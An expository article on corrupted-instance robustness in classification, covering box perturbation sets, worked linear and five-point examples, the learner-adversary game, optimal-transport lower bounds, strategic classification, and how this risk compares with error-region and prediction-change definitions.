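# Corrupted-instance robustness: requiring the correct label everywhere in a box around each sample

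## What does corrupted-instance robustness ask of a classifier?

Corrupted-instance robustness is a standard for classifiers whose inputs may change before the classifier receives them. A classifier is a program that takes a description of something and returns one label from a fixed list, such as spam or not spam, or one of the ten digits. It is robust on a given input if it returns that input's true label for the input itself and for every altered version within stated limits. Most work sets the limits as a box, where each number in the description may move up or down by at most a fixed amount. The standard is the same whether the change is an accident, such as a sensor wearing out, or made by somebody who wants a wrong answer.

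The subject drew wide attention after Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that changes too small for a person to notice could make an accurate image classifier fail. In one of their examples, reproduced in Gourdeau's *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023), a network labelled a picture of a school bus correctly but labelled a slightly altered copy an ostrich. A good score on ordinary test inputs is therefore weak evidence that a classifier will label altered ones correctly, and researchers needed a separate measure.

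### Clean inputs and clean error

A classifier's input is a list of numbers called features. A grey image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 brightness values, and a patient's record may be a list of test results. We write x for the list, h for the classifier and h(x) for the label it returns. The true labelling c gives each input its correct label, c(x). Nobody has a written rule for c, but people can supply its value for particular examples.

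Some inputs turn up often and others never. The data distribution describes how likely each one is, and a clean input is an input as it comes from that distribution, before anything has happened to it. The clean error of h is the probability of a wrong label on a clean input:

clean error = Pr over x of [ h(x) ≠ c(x) ]

Developers estimate a classifier's error rate by counting its mistakes on labelled examples kept out of training. Sixteen mistakes in 1,000 examples give an estimate of 1.6%, or a clean accuracy of 98.4%.

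In many tasks, the input does not determine the label. For example, one patient may have a disease while another with identical test results does not. The distribution must then be over pairs (x, y) of inputs and labels, as in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), and y replaces c(x) in the formulas. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues point out in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) that the corrupted-instance definition also applies in this case.

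### The box and the risk

Corruption here means any change to an input at the time of use. To reason about corruption, we have to state which changes are possible. We do this with a perturbation set, which contains every input that a given clean input x may become, including x itself. Learning theorists often leave this set general. For example, *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) uses a map U that assigns to each x its allowable alterations U(x).

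The usual choice is the box of radius ε around x, which contains every x′ whose features each lie within ε of the matching feature of x. It is also called the ℓ∞ ball, because the ℓ∞ distance between two lists is the largest gap between matching entries. With two features the box is a square with sides of length 2ε, and with three it is a cube. With 784 features it has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, at each of which every feature differs from that of x by exactly ε.

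*Learning and inference in the presence of corrupted inputs* (Feige, Mansour and Schapire, 2015) gives the example of a firm that uses a classifier to decide who gets a bonus. An employee's true record is x, and c(x) is whether she deserves a bonus. Before the record reaches the classifier, a manager rounds her working hours up or down, or exaggerates her part in a project. The classifier receives only the doctored record x′, but it must still output c(x).

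Corrupted-instance risk is the probability of drawing a clean input for which some allowed change leads to a wrong label:

corrupted-instance risk at radius ε = Pr over x of [ there is an x′ in the box of radius ε around x with h(x′) ≠ c(x) ]

Rival definitions compare h(x′) with h(x) or with c(x′) instead, and can give different answers.

Only x is random in this formula. The formula assigns no probabilities to points within the box, so a single misclassified point counts against the classifier as much as a box full of them. It also doesn't matter whether anyone could find that point. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, note that the definition concerns only whether such an x′ exists, and that finding one may be computationally infeasible. The formula is more lenient about inputs far from the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text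 on deep learning theory, describes the aim as stable predictions around typical data, not necessarily throughout the input space.

At radius 0 the box contains only x, so corrupted-instance risk equals clean error. As ε grows, each new box contains the old one, including every x′ that produced a wrong label, so the risk cannot fall. It is therefore never below clean error, and a mistake on a clean input remains a mistake at every radius.

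A very large radius makes the requirement useless. Where features have a limited range, as pixel brightness does, a large enough box covers the entire input space. Gourdeau and colleagues remark that the classifier would then have to return the same label everywhere. It would be wrong on every input with a different label.

### A linear example

For a linear classifier, nobody has to search the box. Such a classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant b, and returns + if the score w·x + b is positive and − if it is negative. Suppose the true label is +. The worst corruption is then the one that lowers the score most. Each feature enters the sum on its own, so each can be pushed separately: a feature with a positive weight goes down by ε, and a feature with a negative weight goes up by ε. Every such move costs ε times the absolute value of the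 weight, and therefore

largest drop in the score over the box = ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)

where d is the number of features. If the true label is −, the worst corruption raises the score by the same amount. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, use this expression, which they write as ε‖w‖₁, to train linear classifiers directly on their worst case.

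A linear classifier with w = (2, −1) and b = 0 gives the input x = (0.6, 0.5), whose true label is +, a score of 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7, so it labels the clean input correctly. The absolute weights add up to 3, so the score drops by 3ε at the worst point of the box. At ε = 0.2 that point is (0.4, 0.7), where the score is 0.1, so every point in the box still gets +. At ε = 0.25 the worst point is (0.35, 0.75), where the score is −0.05, and the input counts as a failure even though nearly all of the box still gets +. The threshold is ε = 0.7/3, or about 0.233.

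To go from single inputs to a risk, suppose the data distribution has four equally likely inputs and a score of exactly zero counts as a mistake.

| Clean input | True label | Score | Smallest ε at which it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.5) | + | 0.7 | about 0.233 |
| (0.9, 0.3) | + | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| (0.2, 0.7) | − | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| (0.5, 0.8) | − | 0.2 | 0 (already wrong) |

The clean error is 1/4. The corrupted-instance risk is 1/2 at ε = 0.2, 3/4 at ε = 0.25, and 1 for all ε ≥ 0.5.

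An example with two features understates the usual danger. The sum of absolute weights has one term per feature, so the possible change in the score grows with the number of features even when ε is fixed. For n features with an average absolute weight of m, Goodfellow and colleagues give this change as εmn. With 784 pixels, m = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, it is 0.784, enough to change the sign of a score of 0.7 without moving any pixel by more than 0.01.

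They also tested a linear classifier (a logistic regression) that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rose from 1.6% on clean images to 99% when every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, moved by 0.25 in the worst direction. That direction is known exactly for a linear model, so the two figures estimate its corrupted-instance risks at radius 0 and radius 0.25. People can easily read digits altered by this much.

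### Why a box?

The definition works with any perturbation set, but a box is the obvious choice when all we know about each feature is a limit on its error. This is common in engineering. In *Towards Combining Probabilistic and Interval Uncertainty in Engineering Calculations*, Starks, Kreinovich and colleagues describe the typical case, in which the maker of a measuring instrument guarantees that the error is at most Δ but gives no information about how likely different errors are. The true value may then lie anywhere within Δ of the reading. With several such instruments, each with its own guarantee and no known link between their errors, the possible combinations of true values fill a box.

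The sides of the box need not be equal. If feature i may be off by up to Δᵢ, the worst change in a linear score is the sum of the terms |wᵢ|Δᵢ. A single ε suits features that share a scale, as pixels do. Features with different scales, such as age and blood pressure, need separate bounds or must first be rescaled to a common scale.

Rounding also leads to a box. Digital images often store 8 bits per pixel and so discard everything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that it is not rational for a classifier to treat two inputs differently when every feature differs by less than the precision of the data. This argument covers only a very small ε. For a radius of 0.25 on handwritten digits, they argue instead that nearly every pixel represents either ink or no ink, so a moderate shift in brightness doesn't change the meaning. In *Towards Deep Learning Models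 Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) want the perturbation set to capture which images look alike to people. They adopt the box as a natural notion of this similarity and call for more comprehensive notions.

Requiring the correct label at every point of a box imposes infinitely many constraints. For linear problems, these reduce to one constraint, with a sum of absolute values as a safety margin. *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* (Gorissen, Yanıkoğlu and den Hertog, 2015) lists the forms a linear constraint takes under different sets. With a box, the problem remains a linear program, one of the easiest kinds to solve, while an ellipsoid turns it into a conic quadratic program.

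Not every function is this easy to handle. Starks and colleagues report that even for the variance of a list of numbers, finding the exact range over a box is NP-hard in general, which means roughly that the worst-case computing time grows exponentially with the length of the list. Neural networks are also nonlinear, so the short formula above does not give their worst case.

### Where the definition and its names come from

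Guarding against every member of a set, without assigning probabilities, is older than its use in machine learning. The approach belongs to robust optimization, the branch of mathematics that looks for decisions that remain acceptable whatever values the uncertain quantities take within a given set. Gorissen and colleagues credit Soyster with the first published study, in 1973. In *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*, Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2010) attribute the field's rapid growth to work by Ben-Tal, Nemirovski and El Ghaoui in the late 1990s and to better algorithms and computers.

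The set-based approach appealed partly because it was fast. In their portfolio example, a laptop solved 600 set-based problems in a little under ten minutes total, while eight exact probabilistic versions took about 5.2 hours.

In machine learning, *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features* (Dekel and Shamir, 2008) had already defined a risk of the same form. Their motivating examples were a contaminated blood sample and a fingerprint scanner with a greasy smudge on it. Their adversary could delete any group of features whose total importance stayed under a limit, and could choose a different group for each input, so the perturbation set was not a box.

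Corrupted inputs then became the main subject of two models from 2015. In *Robust Probabilistic Inference*, Mansour presents joint work with Rubinstein and Tennenholtz in which an adversary picks one of a finite number of rules for modifying the observations before the input is known. The motivating cases are spam and hardware failure. In the other model, by Feige and colleagues, the adversary sees the input first. The formula above uses this stronger adversary. Their model still has a finite list of possible corruptions for each input instead of a box, and it has no notion of distance.

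The box came from work on neural networks. Mądry and colleagues start with a loss, which measures how badly the model does on one input. They take its largest value over the perturbation set and average that over the data distribution. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the largest value is 1 exactly when the classifier mislabels some point in the set, so the average is the corrupted-instance risk.

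By 2018 several definitions of robustness were in use, often under the same terms. Diochnos and colleagues sorted them and named this one "corrupted instance" because the classifier must give the original instance's true label when it sees only a corrupted version. A year later, Gourdeau and colleagues gave the same formula as the "constant-in-the-ball" risk, under which the classifier must be right at the centre of the ball and must not change its label anywhere inside. Gourdeau's thesis also calls it "corrupted input" robustness.

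Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, also choose the corrupted-instance version for their risks. They note that the alternative based on c(x′) typically can't be measured, because altered points usually have no labels. The corrupted-instance version needs labels only for clean inputs, which an ordinary test set provides.

### Corrupted inputs and corrupted training data

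Corrupted-instance robustness concerns inputs that change after training. Dekel and Shamir suppose that developers can collect a training set under controlled conditions, and that corruption begins when the classifier is put to use. Feige and colleagues likewise give the learner an uncorrupted sample with correct labels.

Poisoning is a different problem, in which an attacker alters the training data and so affects what the classifier learns. Security researchers use the term evasion only for attacks on inputs at test time. Protection against one does not necessarily help against the other. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives the example of a model trained on worst-case perturbations that still carries a backdoor, a hidden trigger planted through the training set.

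Wrong training labels are a separate problem. In the classical model of random label noise, the inputs are intact but some labels are wrong. In the malicious noise model, an adversary may replace a small fraction of the examples with anything. Feige and colleagues contrast malicious noise with their own setting, where the adversary may change every input, but each only in a limited way.

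## Why aim at the label of the original input?

In the bonus example, the firm receives a doctored record but wants to reward the work that the employee really did. The case for corrupted-instance robustness as the firm's target has three premises:

1. The right decision depends on a fact about the original input x, its label c(x).
2. The classifier receives only x′, a possibly altered version of x.
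3. x′ lies in a known perturbation set around x, but nobody knows how likely each alteration is.

The firm should therefore look for a classifier with a low corrupted-instance risk, because its error rate cannot exceed this risk under any corruption process that stays within the set.

A corruption process here is any procedure that takes x and returns some x′ from its perturbation set. It may use randomness, and it may depend on the true label and on the classifier. Whenever the classifier mislabels x′, the set around x contains at least one mislabelled point, namely x′ itself. Therefore, for every such process,

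Pr [ h(x′) ≠ c(x) ] ≤ corrupted-instance risk of h

A process that returns a mislabelled point whenever the set contains one reaches the limit, so no smaller number would hold for all processes. In *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, Pydi and Jog (2019) define the risk directly as the largest expected loss over all random procedures that move no input farther than ε.

The limit also covers faults that affect many inputs together. If a faulty camera shifts every picture it takes on one day, the errors come in a cluster, but there still can't be more errors than pictures from that day with a mislabelled point in their box.

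### Do the premises hold?

In many applications, the label describes something that the corruption doesn't change. Noise in a scan, for example, doesn't change whether the patient has a tumour. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (Campi, Carè and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an unmanned car that must recognise a traffic warning sign even if somebody has put a sticker on it. This reasoning fails when the alteration changes the fact itself, for example when an employee really works the extra hours.

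Whether the original input can be recovered often depends on how much money one is willing to spend. A firm can audit timesheets, and a laboratory can repeat a blood test. Even partial information about the original may help. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) analyses a variant in which the classifier also receives a list of m labels, made up of the correct one and others chosen by the adversary. The lowest achievable error never rises as the list gets shorter, and it reaches zero when only the correct label remains. Where such information is cheap, it may be better to spend money on it than on a more robust classifier.

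The premise about a known set is the hardest to satisfy. Feige and colleagues assume that the learner knows every corruption that each input can undergo, and *Robust inference and local algorithms* (2015), a survey of this line of work, likewise restricts the adversary to a known class of modifications. In practice, somebody has to choose ε. If the choice is too small and x′ falls outside the box with probability δ, the guarantee weakens to

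error rate ≤ corrupted-instance risk + δ

which is still useful if δ is small. If the choice is too large, the classifier has to satisfy demands that no real corruption makes.

Developers can use different perturbation sets for training and for bounding the risk. Campi and colleagues, who work on predicting numbers instead of labels, train with a few altered copies of each example and then bound the risk for the full perturbation set. Their bounds hold even for a model trained without any altered copies, so a developer can try several sets and see how the risk grows.

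The other half of the premise is that the developer does not know how often each corruption occurs. A developer with reliable figures could minimise the average error instead.

### The game between learner and adversary

Feige and colleagues express the argument as a game between a learner, who wants few errors, and an adversary, who wants many. One side's gain is the other's loss, so the game is zero-sum. It proceeds as follows:

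1. The learner settles on a classifier h.
2. An input x comes from the data distribution D.
3. The adversary sees x and picks a corrupted input z from the allowed set ρ(x).
4. The classifier receives z and outputs a number h(z) between 0 and 1, the probability with which it answers 1.
5. The learner loses |h(z) − f(x)|, where f(x) is the true label of x, either 0 or 1. This is the probability of a wrong answer.

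The learner's expected loss is

L(h) = E over x of [ max over z in ρ(x) of |h(z) − f(x)| ]

If h is deterministic, this is the corrupted-instance risk. The maximum is inside the expectation because the adversary chooses z separately for each x.

In the formula, the adversary also knows h. This does not hurt the learner if both sides may randomise. By the minimax theorem, the value of the game is the same if the adversary must first announce how it will corrupt each input and the learner then picks the best reply. The learner can therefore publish the probabilities it uses, as long as the adversary cannot predict the outcome of each random draw.

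In the bonus example, the adversary is a manager who wants bonuses for his friends and none for other people, so he will push some records up and others down. Suppose he may round working hours up or down to a multiple of five, and a bonus requires more than 40 hours. If one employee worked 38 hours and another 42, the manager can report 40 for both. The firm then has to give both records the same answer, which will be wrong for one of the employees. No amount of training data or computing power helps, because the information is no longer in the record.

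### The lowest reachable error

Such collisions determine how low the corrupted-instance risk can go. The conflict graph, which Feige and colleagues call the interference graph, has a point for each possible input. An edge connects an input with label + to one with label − whenever the adversary can turn both into the same corrupted input. With boxes of radius ε, two inputs with opposite labels conflict exactly when no feature differs between them by more than 2ε, because that is when their boxes overlap. We assume for now that all inputs are equally likely.

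The adversary looks for a matching, which is a set of connected pairs in which no input appears twice. It moves both members of each pair to a point they share. Whatever label the classifier returns there, it gets one of the two wrong, so a matching with k pairs forces k errors.

The learner looks for a vertex cover, which is a set S of inputs that includes at least one end of every connection. It allows errors on the inputs in S and protects all the others. For any corrupted input z, all the inputs outside S that could have become z have the same label, because two with opposite labels would be connected and S would have to contain one of them. The classifier returns this shared label, or any label if there are no such inputs, so it can make errors only on members of S.

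The minimum number of errors is therefore at least the size of the largest matching and at most the size of the smallest vertex cover. Every connection in the graph joins a + to a −, so these two sizes are equal by a theorem of König and Egerváry. The lowest achievable risk is this shared size divided by the number of inputs.

For a small example, take one feature, a radius of 0.5 and five equally likely inputs:

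| Clean input | True label | Box of radius 0.5 | In conflict with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | − | −0.3 to 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 1.0 | + | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.2 and 1.5 |
| 1.5 | − | 1.0 to 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 3.0 | + | 2.5 to 3.5 | none |
| 5.0 | − | 4.5 to 5.5 | none |

All five inputs are different, so a classifier can have a clean error of 0. Under corruption, every classifier must make at least one error in five, because the adversary can move both 1.0 and 1.5 to 1.25. Both conflicts involve the input 1.0, so the learner's best cover is {1.0} and the adversary can't force a second error. A classifier that returns − up to 2.25, + from there to 4, and − above 4 is right everywhere in the other four boxes, so it has the lowest possible risk, 0.2.

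The limit rises in steps as the radius grows. It is 0 below a radius of 0.25, where no boxes with opposite labels overlap, and 0.2 from 0.25 up to 0.75. At 0.75 the boxes around the inputs 1.5 and 3.0 also overlap. The adversary can then match the input 0.2 with 1.0 and 1.5 with 3.0, which raises the limit to 0.4. The limit stays at 0.4 for larger radii because a classifier that always returns − is wrong only on the two + inputs.

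Unequal probabilities change which inputs the learner should give up. If 1.0 had probability 0.6 and the other four inputs 0.1 each, giving up 1.0 would mean a risk of 0.6, while giving up the inputs 0.2 and 1.5 would mean a risk of only 0.2. Feige and colleagues prove the general version, in which the adversary may split an input's probability among several pairs. They show that the smallest total probability of any cover equals the highest risk the adversary can force, and that the learner never has to answer at random.

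To solve the graph directly, a computer has to go through every possible input, and a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 2⁷⁸⁴ possible values. Feige and colleagues therefore work out the answer for one corrupted input at a time. Their algorithm examines only the inputs that could have produced it and a small neighbourhood of the graph around them. Its running time grows with a power of the logarithm of the number of inputs, and its error rate is close to the best possible. However, this running time is for a constant number of corruptions per input, so the method is practical for short lists of corruptions but not for boxes over hundreds of features.

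### When the adversary has to choose in advance

Some corruption can't depend on the individual input. A badly calibrated scale, for example, adds the same amount to every weight. The game that Mansour, Rubinstein and Tennenholtz study fits this case because the adversary commits to a rule in advance. In *Robust Learning and Inference*, Mansour reports efficient near-optimal methods for both orders of play.

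Suppose the only possible alterations in the five-point example are to subtract 0.5, change nothing, or add 0.5. An adversary who sees each input first can still turn both 1.0 and 1.5 into the same number, so the lowest reachable error remains 0.2. An adversary who has to choose one alteration for all inputs is weaker, because two different inputs can become the same number only under different alterations. After alteration, 1.0 may be an unchanged + or a − that has moved down from 1.5, and 1.5 may be an unchanged − or a + that has moved up from 1.0.

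The learner's best reply is to answer + with probability 2/3 at 1.0 and with probability 1/3 at 1.5, and to answer correctly elsewhere. Its error rate is then 2/15, or about 0.133, under each of the three rules. The learner cannot do better, because an adversary who picks each rule with probability 1/3 forces at least this error rate on any classifier.

To give the weaker adversary the power of the stronger one, we would need a separate rule for every combination of choices. Three alterations and five inputs give 3⁵ = 243 combinations, and this number grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Feige and colleagues acknowledge that their stronger adversary may raise the error rate. That adversary is the right model for a manager who reads each file before changing it, but it is harsher than necessary for a faulty scale.

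This dependence on timing is a general feature of worst-case reasoning. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2007) examines two games in which a bookie chooses a probability distribution from a given set, either before or after the other player makes an observation. Choosing later gives the bookie more power, and the best worst-case rule can differ between the two games. A worst-case analysis therefore has to specify when the adversary moves.

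### Limits for continuous data and for images

Later work extended the lowest reachable error from finite lists of inputs to arbitrary distributions. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, consider two equally likely classes. Think of the inputs with label + as a heap of sand and those with label − as a hole of equal volume. A transport plan assigns each grain a place in the hole. Moving a grain costs nothing if its starting point and its destination are in conflict, and costs 1 otherwise. If T is the lowest total cost for one unit of sand, then

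lowest reachable corrupted-instance risk = (1 − T) / 2

The plan corresponds to the matching. A share 1 − T of the sand is in conflicting pairs, and the classifier must get one of the two inputs in each pair wrong. Bhagoji and colleagues remark that, for finite sets of inputs, their theorem is essentially the König–Egerváry theorem. Pydi and Jog found a simpler proof of a similar formula. At radius 0, the formula gives the lowest possible clean error. If some plan moves every grain by no more than 2ε, T is 0 and no classifier does better than guessing.

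For normal distributions, the lowest achievable risk has a closed form. Suppose one feature is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 in both classes, with mean +2 in one class and −2 in the other. The lowest achievable risk is then about 2.3% at radius 0, 15.9% at radius 1 and 50% at radius 2, where the adversary can make the two classes look identical.

With several independent features, the box reduces each class mean's distance from zero by ε, and any distance smaller than ε becomes zero. Weak features therefore disappear first. For example, suppose one feature has means of ±2 and a hundred others have means of ±0.2, all with standard deviation 1. A classifier that uses all of them can reach a clean error of about 0.2%. A box of radius 0.2 reduces the weak features' means to zero and the strong feature's means to ±1.8, which raises the lowest reachable risk to about 3.6%.

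For images, nobody knows the true distribution, so researchers compute the limit for a sample. Bhagoji and colleagues used 2,000 training images from each of two classes in MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). With pixel brightness scaled from 0 to 1, the limit for boxes was almost always 0 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST at radii below 0.5. At 0.5, the adversary can turn every pixel of every image the same mid-grey. On CIFAR-10 the limit was 0 up to a radius of 0.2, but the training methods of the time had produced robust classifiers only up to 0.1. Pydi and Jog found a limit of 0 for a different pair of CIFAR-10 classes at radii up to 40/255, or about 0.16.

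These zeros mean that conflicts between the sampled images do not limit classifiers at the usual radii, but a classifier with zero risk on new images may still not exist. If all sampled images with opposite labels are more than 2ε apart, a classifier can reach zero risk on the sample by copying the label of the nearest sampled image. However, a few thousand images are thinly spread over a space with thousands of dimensions, and the full distribution may contain pairs with opposite labels that are much closer together.

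Pydi and Jog point out that the true limit may be higher for this reason. They also computed limits after replacing each image with a cloud of noisy copies, as developers sometimes do in training, and measuring changes by Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squared changes). When the noise had a spread of half the mean distance between images of different classes, the CIFAR-10 limit at a radius of 3 was at least 0.25, compared with 0 for the raw sample. This figure depends largely on the choice of noise, so it illustrates how much overlap matters but doesn't estimate the limit for real photographs.

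### More than two labels

With three or more labels, Dai and colleagues need to record every group of differently labelled inputs that the adversary can turn into the same point, not just the conflicting pairs. Let qᵥ be the worst-case probability that the classifier labels input v correctly. The classifier's label probabilities at the shared point add up to at most 1, so the qᵥ in each group must too. Maximising the average of qᵥ under these constraints is a linear program, and its solution gives the lowest reachable error.

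A classifier may now have to answer at random to reach the limit. An example is three equally likely inputs with different labels, where every two perturbation sets overlap but no point lies in all three. A classifier with fixed answers can be correct throughout only one of the sets, so its error is at least 2/3. If it instead picks between the two possible labels with equal probability in each overlap, every input has a worst-case chance of 1/2 of being classified correctly, and the error falls to 1/2.

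This exact arrangement can't occur with boxes, because if every pair of boxes with parallel sides overlaps, all the boxes share a point. But five equally likely inputs with three labels can form a ring in which each box overlaps only its two neighbours, and neighbours have different labels. Fixed answers can then be correct throughout at most two of the five boxes, so the error is at least 0.6, while random answers can lower it to 0.5.

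*The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification* (García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim, 2022) expresses adversarial classification as an optimal transport problem with one distribution of mass per class. The solution to this problem gives both the best classifier and the adversary's best strategy.

On real images, larger groups had little effect on the limit. For CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean radius of 3, Dai and colleagues counted about 3 million conflicting groups of three images and 10 million of four, but including them gave the same computed limit as using pairs alone.

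The gap between the limit and the error of actual classifiers was much larger. On a task with three CIFAR-10 classes (planes, birds and ships), the error of a network trained for robustness did not fall much below 0.6 at a radius where the limit was close to 0. This gap was wider than earlier work had found with two classes. Some models come with a certificate, a proof that their label is correct throughout an input's perturbation set. The best of these on a public leaderboard had an error of 0.6 on CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean radius of 1, where the limit was 0. Dai and colleagues suggest that the networks may be unable to represent the best classifier, or that training may fail to find it. Their limits are also for samples of images, so part of the gap may come from conflicts that the samples do not contain.

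### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

Most corruption, such as a smudge on a lens, is not designed to cause errors, so the most harmful point in a box may never occur in practice. A learner that prepares for that point anyway does worse on ordinary inputs.

The five-point example gives a rough idea of how much accuracy the cautious classifier described above can lose. Suppose that each input receives the worst possible alteration with probability p and otherwise arrives clean. The cautious classifier always mislabels 1.0, so its error rate is 0.2 for every p. A classifier that labels all five clean inputs correctly must return + at 1.0 and − at 1.5. Each of these points lies in the other's box, so the adversary can cause an error on both inputs. If the classifier is well chosen, these are the only two inputs that fail, and its error rate is 0.4p, which is lower than 0.2 when p is below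 0.5.

Feige and colleagues give two reasons to plan for the worst case anyway. A guarantee against an adversary also holds in every milder setting, and some corruption is malicious. The second reason is stronger than it may look, because when someone benefits from errors, the value of p depends on the classifier. A spammer who finds one wording that gets through will use it in every message, so last year's figures, which worst-case planning doesn't need, are a poor guide to next year's.

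The first reason is weaker, because a guarantee that holds in milder settings may still be poor there, as the comparison above shows for small p. The guarantee is most useful when p is completely unknown. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* notes that its interpretation of worst-case rules still makes sense in several practical situations without an actual adversary.

The box also restrains the adversary by limiting the change to each input separately. Pydi and Jog compare it with another popular worst case, in which the adversary may change the whole distribution of each class as long as the average movement is at most ε. That adversary can leave most inputs alone and move a few very far. The risk under that adversary is never lower than under the box-style limit with the same ε.

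The objection therefore has little force for deliberate manipulation, except over the choice of radius. It is much more persuasive for accidental faults with good records. A hospital that has logged ten years of scanner errors knows a lot about how often they occur, and the corrupted-instance target does not use this knowledge.

### When the change is real

People often change their inputs because they know a classifier will judge them. Strategic classification is the study of this behaviour. Its central distinction is between faking, which changes the input but not the label, and real change, which changes both.

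Suppose a company tests applicants, and people can do the job if their true score is at least 60. An applicant at 55 can raise her result to 65 by buying the answers or by studying. If she buys the answers, she still can't do the job, so her original label is the right target and the company should reject her. Studying, however, makes her able to do the job. Her original label is then out of date, and a classifier that still predicts it rejects a qualified applicant.

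Corrupted-instance risk can be badly misleading in the second case. Suppose that applicants can change their results by up to 10 points, but only through a real gain or loss of skill. A rule that accepts everyone with at least 60 then makes no mistakes. Its corrupted-instance risk still counts every applicant who started at 50 or above but below 70 as a failure, because those below 60 could rise to 60 and the rest could fall below it. A company that tried to lower this risk would be trying to fix errors that the rule does not make.

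Faking creates real conflicts, because an applicant with a true score of 55 who cheats and an honest applicant with 62 can both submit a score of 62. The company can reduce such conflicts if it knows what applicants want. Applicants who want the job only fake higher scores, so the perturbation set runs from x to x + 10. Two applicants then conflict only if their true scores are at most 10 points apart, instead of 20. If the company could count on everyone to cheat by exactly 10 points, it could raise the pass mark to 70 and make no errors. But a worst-case learner can't use that rule, because it also has to allow for honest applicants, and the rule would reject one with 62.

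Real and fake changes often happen together. An applicant may raise her score from 55 to 61 by studying and then to 68 by cheating. The sensible target is her label at 61, after the real change and before the fake one. Corrupted-instance robustness still applies if we treat 61 as the original input and only the last 7 points as corruption. The classifier can't separate the two changes from the 68 alone, so the company needs other information, such as a second test under supervision.

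Even with the right target, the training data may stop representing the people who apply. The data comes from applicants who had not yet responded to the rule, and once a pass mark gives people a reason to study, the distribution of true scores shifts. A box around each old clean input doesn't correct for this, because it treats every movement as leaving the label unchanged.

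## How does it differ from other definitions of robustness?

Corrupted-instance risk compares the classifier's answer with the sample's original label, even when changing the sample also changes its true label, as when an applicant raises her test score by studying. Other definitions of robustness use the new label, or no true label at all. Liu warns in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) that researchers often confuse these definitions and then make claims that only seem to contradict each other.

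The three main definitions differ in what they compare with h(x′), the classifier's label for the altered input. Corrupted-instance risk uses c(x), the true label of the original. The other two are:

error-region risk = Pr over x of [ there is an x′ in the box around x with h(x′) ≠ c(x′) ]

prediction-change risk = Pr over x of [ there is an x′ in the box around x with h(x′) ≠ h(x) ]

Error-region risk is the probability that some allowed change moves a clean input into the error region, the set of all inputs that the classifier mislabels. Gourdeau and colleagues call it "exact-in-the-ball" risk, because the classifier must match the true labelling exactly at every point of the ball. Prediction-change risk depends only on whether the classifier's own output stays the same, not on the true labels.

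For example, suppose the true label is − below 1 and + at 1 and above. The only clean inputs are 0 and 10, which are equally likely. The radius is 2, so the boxes run from −2 to 2 and from 8 to 12.

| Classifier | Clean error | Corrupted-instance risk | Error-region risk | Prediction-change risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + from 1 (the truth) | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| + from 5 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| + from 9 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
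| always − | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the input 0 becomes 1.5. The true rule then gives +, while the classifier that switches at 5 still outputs −. The correct label is − if 1.5 is a faulty reading of a quantity that is still 0, but + if the quantity has risen to 1.5. Corrupted-instance risk uses the label for the faulty reading and error-region risk uses the label for the real rise, so they rank these two classifiers in opposite orders.

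### What does it take to measure each one?

Prediction-change risk needs no labels, so a firm can estimate it on any inputs it has. However, a classifier that ignores its input, like the one that always answers −, gets a perfect score. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) makes this criticism of earlier work that proved only that a prediction stays constant in a ball.

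Computing error-region risk, unlike corrupted-instance risk, requires the true labels of altered points. Gourdeau and colleagues note that the learner would have to get these labels from outside the training set, for example through membership queries, which are requests for the true label of any input the learner chooses. With 100 binary features, about 19 trillion inputs lie within ten flips of any given one, so the learner could need an enormous number of queries. Finding the corrupted-instance risk exactly would still require running the classifier on all of these inputs, but not knowing their true labels.

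The definitions also differ in what a learner can guarantee about a single input without access to the original. Balcan and colleagues study learners that return a label together with a radius within which the label is sure to be right. Suppose such a learner has the true rule of the example and receives 1.5, whose true label is +. Under the error-region definition, + is correct wherever the input came from. Under the corrupted-instance definition, the original could have been 0.9, whose label is −, so the learner can guarantee + only for changes of up to 0.5. If it receives 4 instead, it can guarantee + for changes of up to 3.

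### When do the definitions agree?

A classifier fails the corrupted-instance test on a clean input x exactly when it mislabels x itself or changes its prediction somewhere in the box. Therefore

prediction-change risk ≤ corrupted-instance risk ≤ prediction-change risk + clean error

and the two risks are equal for a classifier that makes no mistakes on clean inputs. For one with a clean error of 5%, they differ by at most five percentage points.

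This relation depends on the worst case. Liu also considers a single given alteration for each input, and then a wrong prediction may become right by luck. Let A be the clean accuracy and S the share of predictions that stay the same. With two labels, and if predictions change equally often whether they were right or wrong, the accuracy on altered inputs is

A × S + (1 − A) × (1 − S)

With A = 0.9 and S = 0.8, this is 0.74, and 0.02 of that comes from mistakes that the alteration happens to correct. These corrections don't count in the worst case, because the adversary can leave a misclassified input unchanged.

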